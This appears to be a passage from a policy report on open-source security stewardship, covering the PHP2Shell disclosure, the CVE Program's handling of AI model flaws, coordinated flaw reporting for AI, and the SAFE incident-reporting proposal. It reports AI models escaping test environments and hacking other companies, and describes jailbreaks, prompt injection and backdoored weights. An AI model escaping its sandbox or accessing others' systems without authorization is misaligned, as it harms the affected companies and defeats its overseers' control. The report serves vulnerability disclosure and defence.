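The promise also depends on having the source code. For an abandoned open-weight model, a maintainer of last resort could do little more than fix the chat template or post a warning. The limit to the latest version would also matter more for models, because a developer's latest model may differ in size and behavior and so be of little use to a clinic that tested its app on the old one.

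### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP runs on roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known. In October 2026 its developers had to fix two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server. In one, a request that ran out of its allotted memory at certain points could make PHP keep half-prepared data and later use it as if it were complete. The other could make PHP use memory that belonged to an earlier request.

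A developer working for the PHP Foundation had seen the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, after an audit that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why no repair followed. Every proposed fix either broke existing programs, created new ways to crash a server, or required changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on a fix. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could exploit the problem, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay a "structural failure" of the team's decision process and its resources. The team is now moving toward majority decisions.

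On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif and OpenAI each reported that the problem could let attackers run their own code. Another security company, Wiz, reported it independently on August 24. PHP's security team and PHP Foundation staff coordinated the repair, with several people working on it full time, and sent the patch to distributors in advance. They planned to publish on October 22.

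On Tuesday, a forum member citing a "reliable source" posted that two PHP flaws would be announced on Thursday, according to Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026). The poster later said they had not known about the restrictions, as Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reported. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Even after Calif deleted the video, copies circulated and helped others develop attacks, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

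Early on Wednesday the software supplier Chainguard, a founding member of Akrites, shipped the fix to its own users before PHP's release. Attackers could then find the flaws by comparing Chainguard's repaired files with the old ones, while everyone else was still waiting for the fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), which gives Lorenc's argument some support. But if attacks had begun, the better response was to ask PHP to release the fix to everyone.

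PHP moved its release forward by a day. Scherzer, who had been brought in under the Alpha-Omega grant for routine hardening, pushed the changes at 6:30 that morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

InfoQ reported that operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to check that it had installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites, amid fears that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes.

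Irei asks whether this was an emergency or an overreaction. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attackers did obtain password hashes and login secrets from a European government body, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). The low number of known attacks is weak evidence of overreaction, since patching and going offline would have reduced it. Closing a site for a day was a reasonable precaution given what people knew that Wednesday.

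The October release did not protect every vulnerable system. Greig cites a VirusTotal scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on unsupported versions that got no official patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive one. Another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the release, and PHP's developers were still preparing the patch in mid-November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The November updates fixed seven critical flaws, including one that the October release had only partly fixed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

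### Objections to the foundations

Critics of this model worry that large companies will control it. Of the 20 governing board members listed in OpenSSF's 2025 report, 18 work for companies. Akrites charges its members and staffs its response team with their employees, so members will have a strong say in which projects count as critical. Some members also sell security products, a business in which early knowledge of flaws is valuable.

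The founders answer that the fixes go into the public code, where non-members get them free. This is a good answer about the code, but it doesn't settle who hears about flaws first. Akrites has promised to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws. If that means giving a bank the repaired files before the public release, it creates the same risk that Chainguard created in October. Public money can reduce the dependence on large companies, as the German-funded audit of PHP did. Jeff Borek and Mike Linksvayer argue in OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) that funders should also pay for the testing and decisions that follow an audit, the stage where PHP stalled.

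Akrites also gathers thousands of undisclosed flaws in one place, where a spy agency or criminal group that broke into its platform could steal them all at once. *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* argues that the present arrangement is worse, because every additional party that holds an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organization that knows of a flaw has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is then about 5% with five organizations and about 18% with 20. Akrites can therefore reduce the risk of a leak, but only if it tells just a few people about each flaw, not its whole membership. The theft of the whole collection is a separate danger, and the best protection is to fix flaws quickly so that the collection stays small.

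A coalition may also send maintainers more work. Removing duplicates helps, but if 30% of OpenSSL's 70 monthly messages were duplicates, 49 would remain, more than five times the old number. A maintainer still has to review each proposed patch and maintain the code afterward. Filtering out bad reports would help more at some projects. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVE IDs and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Loaned engineers could do much of that sorting if they stay long enough to learn the code.

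### Authority over hosted code and over forks

A foundation's power over a project comes from what it owns and whom it pays. A foundation that owns the project's trademark, its web address and the accounts that publish releases can set conditions for new versions, remove a maintainer's access and mark the project as retired. Many foundations still leave technical decisions to the maintainers. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that PHP's security team includes developers paid by the PHP Foundation but runs separately from it. Although the Foundation could hire people to work on the memory flaw in 2024, it could not order the team to choose a fix.

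The foundation has much less control over forks. An open-source license lets anyone copy and change the code, and the foundation can't withdraw that permission if a fork's owner ignores a security fix. After Heartbleed, developers of the OpenBSD operating system forked OpenSSL to make LibreSSL, and Google made its own fork, BoringSSL. OpenSSL can warn both teams about a new flaw and offer them its patch, but each team decides whether its code has the flaw and what to do about it. A trademark owner can usually stop a fork's developers from presenting it as the original, which helps users tell the two apart but doesn't fix flaws in the fork.

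A foundation that took in an open-weight model would have similar powers over the official copy. It could correct the template, publish new weights, sign the files so users could recognize them, and say which versions it still supported. It would have more authority over the software that runs models. For example, the Linux Foundation already hosts PyTorch, which many developers use to train and run them. A foundation could also offer a repair and publish a warning for the thousands of derivatives on other people's accounts, but it would first need to know which ones had the flaw and have a common name for it.

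## The CVE Program and the dispute over listing model flaws

Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has given each publicly disclosed software flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2025-32434, and published a short record describing it. When an OpenSSL advisory, a Debian patch and a security scanner's warning all use the same CVE ID, a server's owner can tell that they concern the same flaw. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the program, and the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it. By April 2026 the catalogue held 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

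A steward of open models would also need names for the models' flaws. Security companies disagree about whether the CVE Program should assign them, and the answer depends largely on how the program decides what to list.

### How a flaw gets its number

MITRE shares the work of assigning CVE IDs with CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organizations that assign most of the IDs, each within a stated scope. The program had more than 530 CNAs in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are software companies that cover only their own products. Others are researchers, national response teams or hosting sites such as GitHub, which had published more than 7,000 IDs that year by August.

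Suppose a student finds that a small program for converting weight files can overrun its memory. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's supplier, the first chance to assign the flaw an ID. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses, or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root agrees there is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the ID within a further 72 hours.

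If the flaw is still private and the supplier's CNA denies that it is a vulnerability, the student has to use the program's dispute procedure. If the developer is not a CNA, as with most small projects, the student can go to a CNA of last resort, which for much of the world's software is MITRE. MITRE accepts a request from the person who found the flaw if the supplier won't submit one or can't be reached, provided the claim is valid and new.

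The CNA then writes the record. It must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, state the flaw's type or cause, describe it in English, and link to public information about it elsewhere. The CNA has 72 hours after disclosing the ID to publish the record. It should list any repaired versions, but it should assign an ID even if no fix exists. This would matter for models because many of their flaws have no complete repair.

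### Disputed records and products without an owner

A supplier may object that a published flaw is harmless, or that the product was working as intended. MITRE finds that disputes come up more often after publication than before, in some cases because the supplier had no process for handling security reports. If the parties can't agree, the record can stay in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag and an explanation.

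Some disputes over CVE records are never resolved. In October 2025 members of the CVE Board (2025), which represents companies, researchers and government agencies, discussed whether a panel with several points of view should make final rulings. Others preferred to keep both sides' arguments on the record and let users decide. A catalogue of model flaws would probably need the "disputed" tag often, because people disagree far more about what a model should refuse than about whether a program overran its memory.

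CNAs should still assign IDs to flaws in products that suppliers no longer maintain. They must tag a record "unsupported-when-assigned" if it covers only products that no longer get fixes. A flaw that affects both supported and unsupported versions gets a single ID. Lack of support is not itself a vulnerability, so an abandoned model would get an ID only when somebody found a specific flaw in it.

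Finding the right CNA for an abandoned project can be difficult. At the CVE Program's (2026) July 30 forum on AI-found flaws, Daniel Larson of CISA said AI tools were reporting flaws in projects with no obvious CNA. CNAs of last resort sometimes had to make decisions with incomplete technical information, and when an owner later turned up, somebody had to transfer the record.

### A name is neither a ranking nor a repair

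At the same forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record shows that a flaw exists but not whether an organization should fix it first. The priority depends on whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they can reach the vulnerable program. A severity score is optional in a CVE record. Log4Shell had a CVE ID and the highest possible score from the start, and people still download vulnerable versions of Log4j.

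Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, add a severity score, a category of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products to each CVE record. Many scanners rely on that list to match flaws to the programs on a company's machines. The CVE Program and the NVD are separate, and a record can be complete under the program's rules before NIST has looked at it.

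NIST has fallen behind on enriching records, and in April 2026 it narrowed the range it enriches, leaving users to rely on what the CNA wrote for the rest. Two months later, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) summarized an inspector general's report on the database. The backlog had grown from about 13,000 entries to over 27,000, and the report projected 60,000 in 2026. NIST's severity scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time, and about 80% of submissions already came with a score. Much of NIST's scoring was therefore duplicated work of doubtful accuracy, which makes the cut easier to defend, though its product lists are harder to replace.

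In August NIST asked the public how to modernize the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposing four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system. CISA published its own plan for better CVE data in September. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), experts said that the plan left out software identifiers and that CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to judge progress. Scanners need those identifiers to match differently named packages to the same product. The problem is worse for model files, since anyone can re-upload one under a new name.

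### Who pays for the catalogue

On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the CVE Board that its contract to run the CVE Program would expire the next day. The program had received about $40 million the year before, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). MITRE said existing records would stay online but that it would add no new ones. CISA extended the contract by 11 months that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* reported.

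Some Board members had already planned for an interruption. They announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit intended to take over the program, and argued that a resource the whole world relies on should not depend on a single government. European officials had similar worries, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since launched its own vulnerability database, although it is built around CVE IDs.

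The program's funding is now more secure. In January 2026 the Board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", when the extension ended. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the program had moved from leftover money in CISA's budget to a protected line item. Pete Allor, a Board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, called this a huge change, and the Foundation began to reconsider its plans. In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerabilities, told a conference that funding had never been an issue, a claim that is hard to reconcile with MITRE's letter of the year before.

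The settlement did less to make the program transparent. MITRE declined to show the new contract to a Board member who asked repeatedly, and a freedom of information request went unanswered. The Board formally approves the program's rules and can revoke a CNA's status, but CSO Online describes it as largely advisory, with MITRE keeping the final say over operations. A catalogue of model flaws would face the same questions about funding and control. An added difficulty is that many of the most copied models come from China, and their developers may hesitate to send details of unrepaired flaws to a program funded by the US government, as some Europeans already do.

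### Flaws that AI finds

The program's recent decisions about AI mostly concern ordinary software flaws that AI tools discover, not flaws in AI models. The organizations that Epoch AI (2026) tracks had never published more than about 500 high- or critical-severity CVEs in a month before Anthropic announced its bug-finding model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

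More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July forum. Some said they were getting ten times as many reports as before, and many described backlogs and exhaustion. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued against panic, saying that the list is growing partly because people are getting better at finding and recording flaws, and that only a small share of entries need urgent action. His argument holds for companies deciding what to patch, but it is less help to the people who write the records, because they must check every report before they know which ones matter. Katie Noble, a Board member who works at Intel, said at a conference in August that she didn't think the program could keep up.

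The forum made no policy, but by August the program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for a six-month trial. A company in the pilot may assign CVE IDs to flaws its models find in other people's products. A person must validate each finding, the evidence must be reproducible, and the company should propose a fix where feasible. The company may not assign an ID if the product's supplier is itself a CNA.

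If a supplier is not a CNA, the AI company must contact it and explain that the supplier can choose any CNA to handle the flaw. If no other CNA has assigned an ID and published a record after 72 hours, the company may do both. The general rules have a separate 72-hour deadline, which applies when a CNA fails to act on a flaw that is already public.

The 72 hours seem meant to settle who assigns the ID, not when the public learns of the flaw, because the pilot also requires a documented process for coordinated disclosure of medium- and high-severity flaws and tells companies to minimize the time that users are exposed without a fix. But the terms set no minimum embargo, and a literal reading would let a company publish a flaw before anyone had written a patch. Three days is short for a volunteer who may be away for a weekend, so the chance of having a patch ready before publication depends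 largely on how long companies are willing to wait.

The pilot does not make a model's own behavior eligible for an ID. OpenAI was a CNA for its own products before the pilot. Its policy for that role (OpenAI, 2025) excludes false statements by its models and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The policy directs people to separate channels for reporting safety problems.

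### Should a model have CVE IDs at all?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for keeping models out of the catalogue. A CVE ID is supposed to help people find and repair a specific weakness, and NVIDIA argues that the weakness nearly always lies in the software that loads the weights. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an ID would help users fix it. It expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost all cases.

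It compares the situation to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The database carries out the commands correctly. The website is at fault for passing them on without checking them, and the CVE ID is assigned to the website. NVIDIA treats most attacks on models the same way.

| Attack | Where NVIDIA places the fault |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by sending it many queries | The service that allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail |
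| Recovering private training data from a model's answers | The system around the model, which should monitor queries or add privacy protections |
| Jailbreaks, and altered images that fool a classifier | The application that fails to detect or limit hostile inputs |
| Code that runs when a program loads a model file | The loading software or the file format |
| Poisoned training data that plants a backdoor | Possibly the weights themselves |

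The argument works well for a model inside an application but is weaker for open weights, because several of NVIDIA's remedies assume that somebody controls the attacker's access to the model. In a hypothetical case, a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' notes and publishes the weights, and a researcher then gets the model to reproduce one patient's record word for word. Anyone with the file can do the same, with no application to limit their queries. The leak violates confidentiality and is specific to that file, and users could act on a warning by deleting their copies. It therefore seems to pass both of NVIDIA's tests, although NVIDIA counts memorized data among the general properties of machine learning.

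NVIDIA allows one exception, for weights trained on data that someone poisoned to plant a backdoor. These weights are a distinct object that people can track, so they may deserve a CVE ID. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and files come from will often work better.

Supporters of a broader catalogue focus on what defenders need. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, argues that CVE IDs let defenders match advisories, scanners and patches from different companies, and that AI systems have no equivalent standard. Keller believes this leads to inconsistent reporting and uneven repair. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new standards on AI vulnerabilities that are built into established systems such as the CVE Program. Keller's employer, Zafran, and Palo Alto Networks both sell products that help companies manage vulnerabilities, so a longer catalogue would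 serve their interests. NVIDIA has interests too, since it publishes open models and the software that runs them.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. NVIDIA asks whether a model's flaw fits the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, while Keller asks whether people need a common name for it. Both could be right, because people can need a name for a flaw that the program has good reasons not to list. In that case, somebody else should keep a list of such flaws.

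The program's position is closer to NVIDIA's, though less strict. In January 2025 its AI working group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should get IDs, according to the CVE Board (2025). By October this had become a draft playbook for organizations that release products containing AI. It covered unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The Board was still discussing whether to issue a white paper or a blog post, and the program does not appear to have published a final version.

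Until it does, CNAs follow the general rules, under which they may not assign or refuse an ID solely because the product uses AI. A model flaw must meet the same definition of a vulnerability as any other flaw, and that definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy.

### How many AI flaws the catalogue holds

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, studied about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 to measure what CNAs had listed. Because there were too many records to read by hand, Maugeri built a system of AI agents in which one proposed a label for each record and another criticized it. The labels were "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" for conventional flaws in the software that AI products depend on, and "Adversarial AI" for attacks on the AI itself. The system then sorted the adversarial cases using a taxonomy NIST published in 2025.

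About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Conventional supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records, and adversarial attacks 0.52%, or about 670. Disclosures with adversarial implications increased from 2024 onward, but some attack types in NIST's taxonomy hardly appeared.

The two-to-one ratio is consistent with the working group's view that most problems are in the surrounding software, but doesn't prove it. If CNAs reject reports about models, or researchers don't submit them, the catalogue will contain few such flaws however common they are. A record with the adversarial label may also concern an application, as prompt injection records usually do. Slight classification errors also matter because the category is so small. A classifier that wrongly put 0.5% of the non-AI records in the adversarial group would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as Maugeri found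 in total.

### Three reports under the current rules

PyTorch traditionally saves weights in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, so opening one from an untrusted source can run harmful code. PyTorch's documentation recommended opening untrusted files with the setting `weights_only=True`, which was meant to load the weights and block anything dangerous. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that an attacker could craft a file that ran code despite this setting. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

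This is an easy case because the flaw broke a security promise PyTorch had made, and the maintainers agreed that it was a vulnerability. Other CNAs should normally accept that judgment. Products that contain the faulty PyTorch code share its ID. But if a product's developers opened strangers' files without turning the setting on, that product gets its own ID, because they had a safer way to use PyTorch. The malicious model files get no ID, since a CNA must not list general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability.

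Someone could upload a copy of a popular model's weights under a similar name, with a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. CNAs may, but need not, treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. The xz backdoor is a software precedent, with the ID CVE-2024-3094. The rules forbid assigning an ID if a researcher planted the backdoor as a demonstration.

The uploader counts as the supplier of the altered file and is unlikely to help, so the request would probably go to a CNA of last resort. Writing the record is harder than deciding to have one, because the exact file is easy to identify by its hash but other people may have fine-tuned or compressed it. Under the CVE rules, products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share an ID, but a CNA that is unsure whether they share it should assign separate IDs. This rule was written for source code,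 and whether it covers weights is a matter of judgment. Applied literally to 500 derivatives with no record of which model they came from, it could result in 500 IDs. A sensible CNA would more likely publish one record, list the derivatives that testers had confirmed, and mark others as "unknown", which the rules permit.

The ID would still be useful, because a hosting site could attach it to every known copy of the model, and a company could search its list of models for the ID.

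Suppose a researcher publishes a jailbreak prompt that gets 30 independently trained open models to give instructions they normally refuse. Under a CVE Program rule clarified in August 2026, a way around an "inherently imperfect" defense should not count as a vulnerability unless the defense is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule does not mention jailbreaks, but refusal training fits the description well, because developers know that it sometimes fails.

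Anyone can remove the refusals from practically any open-weight model by fine-tuning it. It could be argued that this makes the refusals fundamentally ineffective, but a record of that flaw would have to list practically every open-weight model, and so would not help anyone decide which to replace. It is also hard to identify a security impact when the user is running the model alone, because the user already has full control of the file and gains no access to anyone else's data.

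A flaw exploited through prompt injection can be listed as a vulnerability when it lies in an application rather than in the model itself. The vulnerability database GCVE has a record for a flaw in GitLab, a software-development platform, that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue. The record lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed the flaw. The attack resembled a jailbreak, but the application exposed someone's private data through a flaw that GitLab could fix.

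The rules could still allow jailbreaks to be listed. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an ID, so that people have a way to discuss the issue. If a consensus develops about such "vulnerability-like" issues, the program must consider changing its rules. Even if a developer refuses to list jailbreaks, as OpenAI does, a Root has to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability once it is public.

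If a Root said yes, the 30 models would probably need 30 IDs, because they share no weights. Each developer would then have to decide whether a reworded version of the prompt was the same flaw or a new one. For software, a CNA can ask whether one code change would fix both bugs, but retraining a model against one prompt may block some rewordings and miss others.

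## Reporting behavioral flaws in models: coordinated flaw disclosure and the SAFE proposal

A person who finds that a model gives dangerous advice usually can't get a CVE ID for the flaw and may not know whom to tell. Since 2024, overlapping groups of researchers have been designing a reporting system for such flaws. They borrow the embargo from coordinated disclosure in software, but an open-weight model may still have no fix when the embargo ends.

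### Why one bad answer proves little

Most software bugs are repeatable, so a maintainer can run the reporter's input and watch the program crash. Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a good answer nineteen times and a bad one the twentieth. Developers and users also expect some mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to bypass it every time is worth acting on.

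Suppose a developer states that its model gets drug doses wrong in 2% of answers. A tester who asks 100 questions has an 87% chance of seeing at least one wrong dose, even if the developer's figure is right. Twelve wrong doses would be strong evidence of a problem, because a model with an error rate of 2% would do that badly in only about one test in a million. But the tester also has to show how they chose the questions. Anyone could collect 12 failures from the same model by asking about 600 questions and reporting only the bad answers.

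A report also needs a standard to measure the behavior against, and many developers haven't written one. Whether giving legal advice is a flaw, for example, depends on what the developer intended the model to do.

The same flaw often appears in models from several developers. Longpre and Appel (2025) call such flaws "transferable" in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Each developer has its own form for reporting flaws. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

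### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. Under their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, people would judge each model against what its developer has said about it, whereas the CVE Program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product.

The developer would say this in an extended model card, the document that describes a model to its users. The card would state what the model is for, with measurable targets where possible. One of their examples is a malware detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless files and misses one in ten malicious ones. If a customer showed that it missed three in ten malicious files, that would be a flaw. The card would also list known problems that the developer does not expect to fix within a year, and people could not report those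 as flaws.

A reporter would submit examples of the bad output and explain how they contradict the model card. The developer would check that the examples support the claim and decide whether the behavior violates the card, asking for more data if the sample looked biased. A reporter who disagreed with a rejection could appeal to an independent panel, which could see the developer's confidential data. Accepted flaws would go into a registry called Common Flaws and Exposures, modeled on the CVE catalogue. The reporting system would keep the examples and rerun them on later versions of the model, since a flaw can return after retraining.

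The main weakness is that developers write the cards, so a developer that promises little has few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the sparse card for an early model that the French company Mistral intended as a base for other people's systems. They accept that this purpose rules out many reports. Yet base models most need a steward, because a flaw in one can pass into everything built on it.

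Their remedy is a "common use" clause. Once a set share of users, or a set number of deployments, relied on a model for some purpose, flaws in that use would become reportable, regardless of the uses listed in the original card. A company that hosts its own model could measure such use, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies and would have to estimate it from surveys and unreliable download counts.

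A broader definition would also help. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". If developers accepted implicit policies for behavioral flaws too, a reporter could argue that nobody wants a model to leak passwords, even if its model card never mentions them. However, this would lead to more arguments about what a developer had implied.

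### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, let people test this process on its open model OLMo at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports over two days and won $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool. The model card made deliberately unachievable claims, so participants had many claims they could disprove.

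The panel that judged the reports sent most of them back at the first check, usually because they showed one instance of a known kind of failure, not a pattern. To keep participants engaged, the panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of systematic failure. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks to collect $50 each, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying for single prompts. But the small prizes kept some people going. One security engineer, frustrated by early rejections, learned to demonstrate broader failures and left with $2,350.

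The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide the cases in which OLMo had behaved well. A steward taking reports from strangers about a model they run at home would have no such log, so it would have to rerun the tests itself.

Some of the reported flaws came from how the organizers had set up WildGuard, OLMo's guard model. When WildGuard flagged a harmful request, the system sent the request to OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, and OLMo sometimes complied anyway. A fixed refusal would have been safer. The same weights can therefore look safe or unsafe depending on the software around them. Every operator of an open-weight model chooses that software, so a useful report has to describe the whole setup.

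Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card seemed to support using OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model gave such advice readily, sometimes with invented content. The panel changed the card to rule out that use. The correction was quick and sensible, but it reaches only people who read the current card. Someone who fine-tuned OLMo the month before may have copied the old card or not written one.

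The trial is weaker evidence for other parts of the proposal. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, which is not the same as an appeal to an independent panel. The participants had similar backgrounds, and McGregor and colleagues expect that reports from the general public will require a wider range of experts. They suggest that a developer unable to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use. They left open what developers should disclose and when.

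### Standard reports, legal protection and a coordination center

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 researchers, discusses who should be told about a flaw. Longpre and Appel, summarizing the paper, propose a standard report that lists the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the report should include how often the bad answers appear.

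They also want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules for testing. Companies' terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and these bans could cover ordinary safety tests. The promise matters less for open-weight models because researchers can test a downloaded copy without an account, though the license may still set limits.

Some legal risks remain no matter how open the model is. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, possessing the evidence may be a crime, and a developer's promise can't change that. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that few reporting systems give any guidance on such cases.

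The paper's most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive flaw reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, including developers, hosting sites and app makers. It would also decide how long to wait before telling the public, and consider requests for more time.

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, does part of this job. Its designers surveyed 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts. Three of the systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organizations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Developers said they needed to know the exact version of a model and how the user accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

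FLARE-AI requires reporters to fill in six fields and offers up to about 30. They can then send the report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. When the tool launched on July 1, 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports from it.

For open models, the largest gap is in how the tool routes reports. It chooses recipients based on the model the reporter names, so it can find Meta when someone reports a flaw in Llama, but it does not trace the flaw to people who have fine-tuned Llama. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work.

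### What CERT/CC has learned

FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures for more than three decades. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* concludes that many disputes about disclosure have "no single right answer". Its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* lists difficulties that CERT/CC staff first compiled for internet-connected devices, and now notes that many of them also apply to AI systems.

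In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute says that people who find a flaw in one model seldom check whether other companies' products share it. Experts at CERT/CC and the institute's AI response team plan to check this for reports that arrive through FLARE-AI, and to involve the other companies where necessary.

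In 2019 the company Skylight Cyber found a way to get malware past Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to recognize malicious files. According to Cattell and colleagues, the flaw never received a CVE ID, but CERT still published a Vulnerability Note, its own kind of public advisory. Even without a CVE ID, a coordinator could issue a similar warning about a behavioral flaw in an open model, as long as someone could describe which models had it.

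### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a plan for reporting incidents and some near misses. The Open Secure AI Alliance, one of the coalitions that appeared at about the same time as Akrites, published a draft for comment on August 4, 2026. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it. The trade publication Channel Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had recently escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, and that Hugging Face was among those hacked by OpenAI's models.

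The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Members would report when an AI system got into someone else's computers without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no authorization. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Such an incident would therefore be reportable even if the model had treated a real company as a simulation.

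| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organizations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, where security and legal limits allow |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Members would also preserve the evidence, including prompts and records of what the system did. The first report would stay confidential, but SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and publish advice on preventing them. Under the draft, SAFE would be governed independently, with no single company or industry in control. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

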